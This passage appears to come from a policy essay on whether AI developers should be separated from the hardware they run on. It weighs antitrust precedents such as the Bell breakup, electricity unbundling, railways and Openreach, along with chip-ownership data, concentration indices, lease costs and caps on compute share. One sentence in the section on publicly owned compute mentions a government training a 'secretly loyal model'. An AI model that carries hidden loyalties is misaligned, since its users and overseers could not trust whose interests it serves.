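Developers that rent, such as Anthropic, already take the risk of keeping weights on other companies' hardware. A developer with its own data centers still has to trust its own technicians, and a large cloud company may well be better at guarding buildings than a young AI company is. But using several providers as protection against losing one means keeping copies of the weights with all of them. If each has a 1% chance a year of leaking them, four providers together have a chance of almost 4%. (The 1% is invented.)

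A developer could use its 10-megawatt allowance for its most secret research, but it would still have to put the finished model on rented machines to serve millions of users.

### When integration helps and when it ties a company down

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar choice involving companies that develop AI models and "deployers", the companies that build applications on them. In the version revised in November 2026, the economic model has two periods. In the first, a developer sets a fee for each use of its AI model and decides how much technical information to publish. A deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the AI model for its users, and this experience makes the same AI model cheaper to adapt later. In the second period, a competitor offers another AI model, and the deployer can switch. The information the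 first developer published makes switching easier.

If the developer and the deployer merge, the fee between them disappears. The merged company publishes as much as possible, since its own deployer can't leave, and its effort in the two periods is

$$Q_1 = \frac{(1+\bar\eta)\,\theta}{2c}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{(1+\bar\eta)(1+kQ_1)\,\theta}{2c}$$

Here $\theta$ is the revenue from each use, $c$ sets the cost of effort, $\bar\eta$ is the highest possible openness, and $k$ measures how much experience lowers later costs. An independent deployer keeps $\theta$ minus the fee. In the paper's main example, $\theta$ is 5, $c$ is 1, $\bar\eta$ is 1.5, and the higher of two possible fees is 2.5. The merged company's effort in the first period is 6.25. An independent deployer that pays the higher fee would make half that effort, even with full openness.

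In the main version of the economic model, the merged company must keep using its own AI model in the second period, so it can't switch to a competitor's. If experience matters a lot (a high $k$), it would have had little reason to switch, and the merger increases the two companies' joint profit, the benefit to consumers and total welfare. If experience matters little, the merger can reduce all three, because a competitor's AI model would have been cheaper to adapt.

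In the hardware case, a compute provider takes the place of the developer, and an AI developer takes the place of the deployer. The fee becomes rent, and the effort becomes the work of adapting software to a particular chip. The lesson about rent applies only in part. High rent discourages an AI developer from improving a product if the improvement would attract users and so require more chips. But much of the work of adapting software to a chip is meant to get the same result from fewer chips, and high rent makes that work more worthwhile. The model also includes no shortages and only one deployer, so it doesn't cover a startup that can't get chips because they are all taken.

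Owning hardware doesn't seem to limit a developer's freedom to switch much. Google has its own accelerators and still rents GPUs from SpaceX. Xu and colleagues cover this possibility in an extension where the merged company can use the competitor's AI model for some of its work, which makes the merger less harmful or more beneficial than in the main version. On this reasoning, forbidding developers to own hardware would achieve little, as long as they can also rent elsewhere.

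### After the breakup of the Bell System

The best evidence that separation can be worthwhile comes from the American telephone industry. In the 1970s the Bell System, owned by AT&T, provided more than 85% of local telephone service and 85% of long-distance service, and its subsidiary Western Electric made 82% of telephone equipment. Competitors complained that Bell's local companies refused to connect their calls and equipment. The government sued in 1974. In 1984 the local companies became seven independent firms, which had to give every long-distance company equal access and could not manufacture equipment.

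*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patenting in 232 groups of technologies in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with patenting in 6,144 closely related groups in which it had not. Patenting in the two sets moved in parallel until the government announced the breakup in 1982. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the comparison (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year.

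The increase came from other companies. Nearly two-thirds of it came from firms that had patented before, many of them in the same narrow field, so experienced competitors were ready to enter once Bell's local companies could buy from them. Western Electric's share of the equipment those local companies bought fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

Bell's successors patented less than a combination of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that Watzinger and Schnitzer weighted to match Bell's earlier patenting. The gap was about 107 patents a year, equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. But by a similar method, the successors produced about 16 *more* highly cited patents a year. The estimate for total patents may exaggerate the decline, because IBM makes up 49% of that comparison. The government dropped its case against IBM on the day it announced Bell's breakup, which may have led IBM to invest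 more.

In an earlier remedy, in 1956, the government left Bell intact but made it license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that this led to lasting growth in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. A likely reason is that competitors in telecommunications could now use Bell's inventions but still had to sell their equipment to Bell.

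Bell's local companies resemble a cloud business that competes with its own customers. If Google had to spin off its hardware, the new company could buy Nvidia's chips instead of TPUs, much as the local companies turned away from Western Electric. But a household in 1980 could usually buy telephone service from only one company, while Anthropic has four large suppliers, so Anthropic would gain much less from separation. A startup that no provider will serve would gain more, if providers refuse it because of conflicts of interest.

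### Electricity networks and investment

European governments separated electricity grids from power stations so that grid owners couldn't favor their own generators. Gugler, Rammerstorfer and Schmitt studied investment in power stations and grids in 16 European countries from 1998 to 2007. Countries that required separate ownership later invested less, as did countries that made grid owners carry competitors' electricity. Investment rose when countries set up wholesale markets or let more customers choose their supplier. A later version, *Ownership unbundling and investment in electricity markets* (2013), extends the data to 2008 and reports the same trade-off between competition and the savings from integration.

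Lower investment isn't always a loss, since a protected company may have built more than anyone needed. The cause is also uncertain, because governments often separated grids while privatizing companies or changing how they set prices. The researchers tried to isolate the effect by comparing each reform with investment up to two years later. *The arguments for and against ownership unbundling* finds such statistical evidence generally weak and gives more weight to case studies, in which separate ownership of the grid was a key part of the most successful reforms.

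Separation also raises operating costs. *Vertical Disintegration in the European Electricity Sector* (Gugler, Liebensteiner and Schmitt, 2017) analyzed 28 large European utilities that owned power stations, grids or both between 2000 and 2010. Owning both saved a utility of median size about 14% of its costs, and one of average size, which was much larger, about 21%. An American study cited in the paper put the saving at only about 4%.

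These figures don't transfer directly to AI. Power stations have to match demand at every moment, and the grid has to carry whatever they produce, so the two need constant coordination. A developer can start and stop jobs on rented machines without asking the provider. But the saving was larger for utilities with more patents, the study's indicator of equipment that suits one partner better than others. AI developers that design their own chips have much of this equipment. If separation cost them even 4%, they would lose $640 million a year per gigawatt at 22V Research's price.

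### Railways, quiet and busy

European countries separated tracks from trains so that several companies could run services on the same lines, a different split from the American ban on railroads carrying their own coal. In *The cost effects of investment coordination under alternative vertical structures*, Smith, Sun and Mizutani (2026) compared 33 European and East Asian railways between 1994 and 2017. They added up the costs of tracks and trains, excluded the fees that train companies pay to track owners, and adjusted for traffic, network size and the prices of labor, energy and other inputs.

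Separated railways cost less than integrated ones on quiet networks and more on busy ones. With average investment, the break-even point was about 85 trains a day on each stretch of line; the sample average was 64. By the paper's estimates, a separated railway would cost about 27% less than an integrated one at half the average traffic, and about 14% more at twice the average. An earlier study by Mizutani and Uranishi (2013), of 30 railways up to 2007, found the same pattern. The usual explanation is that on a crowded line, the track owner and the train companies have to rearrange their plans together whenever there is a repair or a late train.

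On separated railways, 10% more investment was associated with about 1% lower costs, while the others showed no clear change. Researchers had predicted that separated railways would handle heavy investment badly. The break-even point rose from 39 trains a day on railways that invested little to about 134 on those that invested a lot. Smith and colleagues suggest that new signals prevent the disruptions that separated companies handle worst, or that outside regulators make track owners spend more carefully, but they didn't test either idea. In their summary table, they recommend integration for a high-investment railway with 110 trains a day, which conflicts with the break-even point of about 134.

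During a chip shortage, when every chip in a data center is busy, a broken rack or a late upgrade disrupts somebody's training run, and the developer and the provider have to decide together whose work to move. In a slump, the provider can use a spare rack. This suggests that separation would be most expensive when chips are scarce, which is also when refusing to serve a competitor is most profitable.

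Abbott and Cohen (2017), in *Vertical integration, separation in the rail industry*, point out that separation is more beneficial when a larger part of an industry can be competitive. For railways that part is fairly small, because tracks are so expensive that only train operators can compete. In AI, several companies can compete to supply the hardware as well as the models.

### BT and Openreach

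Britain tried milder forms of separation. In 2006 BT, the former telephone monopoly, moved its local lines into a division called Openreach, which had to serve competitors on the same terms as BT itself. BT had offered this change to the regulator, Ofcom, to avoid an investigation that could have led to a breakup. In 2017 BT agreed to turn Openreach into a legally separate company with its own board. BT still owns it and sets its overall budget.

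At the start of 2006, competitors had installed their own equipment on a few hundred thousand of the lines, and by 2009 on over five million. The economists Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven studied local broadband markets across the UK in this period and found that the new competitors increased the number of broadband customers only in the early years, but kept improving the quality of service. Cable companies, which had their own lines, raised both. The study measures the effect of opening the lines to competitors, which Ofcom had begun to require before Openreach existed, so it can't show how much the separate division added.

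Openreach also kept investing after it got a separate board. Its full-fiber lines passed fewer than a million homes and businesses in 2017 and about 20 million by late 2025. The separate board may not explain much of that growth, because Ofcom relaxed its price controls on fiber during those years and new companies began laying their own.

Openreach, which runs BT's network, is the nearest precedent for moving Google's hardware into a subsidiary. BT's competitors had one national telephone network to rent, and Ofcom set many of the prices and monitored the company for years. A copper line also does much the same job for every customer, so equal treatment is easier to check than it would be for several generations of accelerators.

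### How far the comparison goes

| Case | Resembles AI hardware | Differs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Bell, 1984 | The owner competed with its customers and also did leading research | One local network in most places; equipment that lasted for decades |
| European electricity | Very large investments, some of which suit only one partner | Supply has to match demand at every moment; the grid is a monopoly |
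| Railways | Coordination gets harder as machines fill up | Nobody can move a track or build a second one cheaply |
| Openreach | Separate management without separate ownership | One national network; prices under a regulator's control |

Investment is more urgent for AI hardware than in any of these industries because chips have short lives. If separation led companies to buy 10% less hardware each year, and the hardware lasted six years, the stock would be 10% smaller after six years. A stock of equipment that lasts 40 years, as many power lines do, would shrink by only 1.5% in that time after the same cut in purchases. Regulators would therefore see the effect of a bad rule much sooner with AI hardware, but developers would also run short of chips much sooner.

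The benefits of separation depend even more on the number of hardware owners. Bell's competitors gained because separation gave them access to customers they couldn't otherwise reach. Where several clouds already compete for a developer's business, separation is unlikely to raise patenting by 19%, but the harm from lost coordination and shorter leases would be no smaller.

All four industries also had competitors that needed the network. Nobody needed access to the data centers Meta built for its own models, so these studies don't estimate what anyone would gain by making Meta rent data centers instead of owning them.

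## Who would hold power after separation

If Google sold Gemini, Anthropic would no longer be renting from a competitor, but it would still need Google's chips. Separation changes who controls the hardware without producing any more of it. The hardware owners' power would depend mainly on how many of them there are and on who buys what the rule forces companies to sell.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

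Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024, according to a summary by Epoch AI. Its detailed figures are slightly higher, at 63% in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, so Epoch AI starts from chipmakers' sales. It uses revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips each maker sold, then divides them among the buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia has many more customers, but for most of 2025 it told investors that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch splits that half using analysts' estimates and checks the results against what the companies spent on equipment.

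Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the middle result with a range. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

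The table compares chip ownership with chip use at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The figures for use come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The ownership totals for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are also Epoch's, as reported by longform.social.

| Company | Owned | Used by its AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | No estimate |
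| Amazon | 2.5 | No estimate |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Oracle | 1 | No estimate |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Most of what it used | 0.6 |
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.2 |

OpenAI ranks first among the developers, but Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, may have had more, since Epoch's estimate for it ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips. Much of the rest probably belonged to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

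These figures have some limits for anyone designing a rule. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* applies no strict legal test of ownership and counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so it can't show who controls a building that one developer has leased for 20 years. The figures are also getting old. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's peak compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, more than a third of the compute sold by the middle of 2026 came after the ownership figures end. The five companies' share may have stopped rising by then, since Nvidia reported that other customers led its growth in the quarter to January.

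### Concentration within a layer and control across layers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Suppose four companies each own hardware and train models, and they have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of both markets. In each market the index is

$$40^2 + 30^2 + 20^2 + 10^2 = 3{,}000$$

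The American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

Now a separation rule splits each company in two. There are eight companies instead of four, but on the first day their market shares and the index are the same as before. The rule has ended common control, which the index doesn't measure.

| Arrangement | Hardware index | Model index | Hardware whose owner also trains models |
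|---|---|---|---|
| Four integrated companies | 3,000 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Eight separate companies | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0% |
| Two equal landlords buy all the hardware | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0% |

The last row shows how separation could backfire. The two landlords, who here own the chips as well as the buildings, have no models of their own to favor, but a developer that dislikes one landlord's rent can only turn to the other. A neutrality rule wouldn't help much, because both landlords could charge every developer the same high price.

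*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) warns against looking only at who owns the models, because several competing models can all depend on the same cloud provider. Separation could lead to this, with more independent developers relying on fewer cloud providers.

Chip ownership is less concentrated today than in the example. Epoch's estimates for the five largest owners give an index of about 1,240, and including the smaller owners would probably raise it to around 1,300. But developers can't rent the chips that Meta uses for its own products or that Google keeps for search, so the rental market may be more concentrated than chip ownership.

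Chip design is certainly concentrated. Nvidia has about 70% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), and that share alone adds 4,900 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. Broadcom and Marvell together have roughly 95% of the business of helping other companies design AI chips. Separating hardware owners from developers would not change this concentration.

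### Three versions of the rule

A legislature could make cloud companies sell their models, or make them sell the clouds and keep the models. Either rule would cover Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX but not Meta. A legislature could also ban only in-house compute, so that every large developer, including Meta, had to use somebody else's machines. The table assumes that no other rules change.

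| | Clouds sell their models | Companies sell their clouds | Ban on in-house compute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | OpenAI and Anthropic gain neutral suppliers; Gemini and Grok lose in-house hardware | OpenAI and Anthropic gain neutral suppliers; Google keeps hardware for its own use | Google, Meta and SpaceX lose most; OpenAI and Anthropic lose the option to build |
| New developers | Gain if a rival was refusing them chips | Gain more if the clouds go to many buyers | Gain little, since they already rent |
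| Landlords | Today's cloud companies keep all their hardware | The new owners gain; small clouds lose their appeal as neutral suppliers | All gain customers that can't leave to build |
| Chipmakers | Little change at first | Nvidia gains if the clouds buy fewer TPUs and Trainium chips | Makers of standard chips gain; makers of chips for one developer lose |
| Governments | Have a few very powerful landlords to supervise | Have separate companies to supervise, but must approve the buyers | Gain outside records of what large developers use |

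Selling the models would hurt cloud companies less than it might seem. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud companies are best placed to profit from AI because developers keep needing more computing, whichever of them succeeds. Anthropic might still run short of computing, because Google also uses its chips for search and advertising, among other things, and in a shortage could put those uses ahead of customers that rent them.

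The result also depends on the buyer. Selling Gemini to OpenAI would end common control, but it would combine OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which together used 54% of the compute that Epoch attributes to the five large developers. A spin-off to Google's shareholders would end common control without reducing the number of independent developers, provided the founders didn't control both companies.

**Selling the clouds** would still leave Google with a lot of hardware if companies could keep machines for their own use, as Ramzanali's bill would allow. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If Google sold that half, it would keep roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. Much of the remaining hardware serves search and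 advertising, but Google could move some of it to Gemini while OpenAI was still looking for a company to rent from.

The new cloud companies would also find it harder to pay for new data centers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are expected to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate in cash, according to an analyst quoted in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026). A cloud company without Google's advertising income would have to borrow even more, and would probably charge its tenants higher rents to cover it.

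**Banning only in-house compute** could leave the conflict of interest intact. In the example with four integrated companies, the largest could move its model onto its competitors' machines and rent its own machines to them. There is enough hardware for all four to do this. Each company would then depend on its rivals but still own both hardware and a model, so it could treat a rival's model badly to help its own. The four might restrain one another because each could retaliate, but a startup with no hardware could not retaliate.

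This version would also protect today's hardware owners from their most likely new competitors. Klein (2026) writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that "the labs are becoming hyperscalers." Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has arranged with Broadcom to develop 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators. Under the ban, OpenAI would have to persuade a hardware owner to buy chips that might be of little use to anyone else.

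All three versions could increase governments' power over developers, because a government that wants to cut off a developer would only have to persuade the owners of the hardware it rents. This gets easier with fewer owners. But governments would share this power very unevenly. The United States and China together control 90% of the world's computing power, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, so a European government would still be dealing mostly with foreign owners.

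### What a new developer would need

Separation makes it easier to start an AI company if unfriendly providers are keeping new developers out, but the cost of leasing hardware may be a bigger obstacle.

Take a startup that wants to train one model with 10²⁶ operations, which by the earlier estimate needs 32,000 chips for 90 days. At the $5.27 per chip-hour that Anthropic paid SpaceX on the June terms, the rent comes to about $364 million. But a landlord that has borrowed to buy the chips may insist on a three-year lease:

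$$32{,}000 \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours} \times 3\ \text{years} \times \$5.27 \approx \$4.4\ \text{billion}$$

The startup would have to commit twelve times the cost of the training run before it knew whether the model was any good. If the landlord also wanted a guarantee for one year's rent, a bank or a rich backer would have to guarantee about $1.5 billion.

Established developers can promise to spend much more than startups can. The Common Dreams opinion column *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* reports that Anthropic has to pay $498 billion of its infrastructure commitments even if it never uses the capacity. A hardware owner would therefore have reason to prefer Anthropic to a startup even if it owned no shares in Anthropic.

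A specialized cloud company could sign the long lease, rent out the chips for three months at a time, and take on the risk that they sit idle between customers. If customers rented the chips 70% of the time, the company would have to charge about $7.50 per chip-hour to cover the lease, which would raise the cost of the startup's training run to roughly $520 million. That is still far less than $4.4 billion, so such intermediaries might help new developers more than changing who owns Gemini would.

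Separation might also remove a source of money for new developers, since the draft clause would ban guarantees from cloud companies and limit their investments to 5%. New developers would depend less on cloud companies, but they would have to raise the money elsewhere, and some wouldn't be able to.

Many companies can enter the market at a lower cost by adapting an open-weight model instead of doing a huge training run. The developers of these models publish the parameters for anyone to use. But companies that adapt them depend on other developers to keep publishing good ones, and they don't add to the number of developers that can train a leading model themselves.

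### When landlords or developers fail

*Off the Rails* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, reports that in late November 2026 chip stocks were about 40% below their June peak and Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price. The drop may be temporary, but a rule that takes years to carry out has to work in bad markets as well as good ones.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like the railroads' could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The railroads are a reasonable precedent. After the panic of 1893, companies with about a quarter of American track went into receivership. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganized many of them into larger systems, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track.

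The AI boom may be larger than the railroad boom was, relative to the economy. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on AI data centers will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Railroad spending averaged 2.24% between 1870 and 1890.

Separation could make hardware owners more likely to fail, because they would have no other business to support them in a slump. Suppose an owner buys $30 billion of hardware that earns $6 billion a year after running costs when every chip is rented. It borrows $24 billion at 8% interest and repays the loan over six years in equal annual payments of $5.2 billion. If its income falls by more than about 13%, it can't make the payments. At 16%, the rate that Common Dreams reports for CoreWeave's long-term debt, the payments would be $6.5 billion a year, and the owner's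 income wouldn't cover them even with every chip rented.

A separation rule would also stop large developers from buying a failing landlord, so the most likely buyer would be another landlord. If the landlord with 40% of the hardware bought the one with 10%, the index would rise from 3,000 to 3,800. American merger law sometimes allows such a deal if the company would otherwise fail and no other available buyer would do less harm to competition. The separation rule would make that second condition easier to meet by ruling out developers as buyers.

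Even so, separation might confine the damage to one market. If the largest of the four integrated companies bought the smallest, concentration would rise in both hardware and models. After separation, a landlord's failure would raise concentration only in hardware, unless developers also failed because they lost their chips. Sharma (2026) makes a similar case in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* for unwinding cross-shareholdings, so that one failure doesn't spread through companies that own parts of each other.

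Developers are also at risk. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* reports that some were offering discounts of up to 75% by July, and describes a price war as a bet that the survivors will dominate the market. Separation wouldn't stop a surviving developer from buying a failed one. The consultants interviewed in Fierce Network's *Frenzied investment in AI is headed toward mass consolidation* expect small startups to be absorbed first, then specialized clouds, and the largest companies years later. If they are right, a slump would remove the new developers and independent hardware owners that a separation rule is meant to encourage.

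Cheap hardware might let new companies enter the market after a crash. Fiber-optic cable left unused after the telecom boom of the late 1990s served internet companies for many years. But chips lose much of their value within about six years, so newcomers would have less time to benefit. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that the benefits probably wouldn't spread as widely as after earlier busts, and that open-weight models may be more useful than the leftover hardware.

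Ramzanali told Hendrix (2026) in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* that lawmakers should prepare for a crash now instead of improvising policy when it comes. A separation law could do this by limiting in advance how large a landlord may grow by buying failed competitors. It could also require a bankrupt landlord's campuses to go to several buyers where possible, even if one buyer offers slightly more for all of them. That requirement would reduce what the landlord's lenders recover, so they would charge more for loans in the first place.

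### Publicly owned compute

A government could also rent out hardware itself. Narechania's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* recommends public cloud services to give customers another supplier and set a baseline for fair prices. This would address concentration among hardware owners, and it might help new developers if the government accepted short leases. But a private company could still own both a cloud and a model.

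A public cloud has to be fairly large to affect prices. The European Union plans to spend about €20 billion on AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, according to CBINEWS's *Token经济* (2026). If each processor were as powerful as two and a half H100s, one site would have about a seventh of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That would be plenty for universities and many startups, but it would put little competitive pressure on a leading developer.

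"Sovereign" compute isn't always public, either. According to Epoch AI, projects backed or arranged by governments outside the United States made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them. If a private cloud company owns the hardware and has one government as its main customer, the country has more hardware, but the public may have little say over who uses it.

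Subsidies are a cheaper alternative. Beijing's city government offers 100 million yuan a year to help companies pay for compute. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models such subsidies in a market where one company provides an AI model and the computing to adapt it, and two competing companies build products on it. It finds that subsidies help consumers only when the costs of computing or preparing data are already fairly low. The paper covers adapting AI models, which takes much less computing than training them from scratch. In a chip shortage, subsidized customers would also bid against one another for the same chips, and much of the money would go to the companies that rent them out.

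Public ownership also gives the state more power. A government with its own large fleet of chips wouldn't need a private company's help to train a secretly loyal model of the kind Forethought describes. An independent public body could run the fleet and publish who uses it, but a government determined to misuse the chips might first replace the body's leaders.

### Limits on one developer's share

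A limit on the share of compute that any one developer can own or rent would address concentration among developers, including hoarding. Detailed proposals for such a limit are hard to find. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) discuss redistributing compute within and between countries, but their "compute caps" are physical limits on how chips connect to one another, not limits on a developer's share. They also warn that badly designed controls on compute could concentrate power.

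In the four-company example, a 30% limit would force the largest developer to give up a quarter of its compute. The model index would fall from 3,000 to 2,400 if a new developer took over those chips, or to 2,600 if the smallest existing developer did. If nobody could afford them, the chips would stand idle and users would have less AI.

The effect of a real limit would depend heavily on what the regulator counted as the whole market. OpenAI used about 9% of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025, but 28% of the compute used by the five large developers. A 25% limit would leave OpenAI plenty of room to grow by the first measure but force it to shrink by the second.

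A developer's share of the world's compute also depends on how chips are compared. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about half of the world's peak compute in mid-2026, but 73% of its estimated capacity for running AI agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on Epoch's inference estimates. A developer with mostly new chips would therefore have a larger share of agent capacity than of peak compute. The capacity estimates are rough, since one of the newest systems ran an actual model at only about half the predicted speed in a test.

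A limit set as a share of the world's compute might not affect anyone for a few years. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15–20% of operational compute at the end of 2025. If their combined share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. The limit would be easier to set early, while no developer would have to give up chips it already uses.

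The limit would also restrict a developer that grew only because people preferred its model. Its customers might face higher prices or have to wait for answers. Exempting the chips that serve users would avoid this, but the developer could also train on those chips. If a developer was over the limit, a regulator could instead stop it from adding hardware until its competitors caught up, which would at least spare its existing users.

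None of this would stop two landlords from buying all the hardware. Preventing that would take a separate limit on how much any one landlord may own. With a limit of 30%, there would have to be at least four landlords, and the hardware index could never exceed 2,800.
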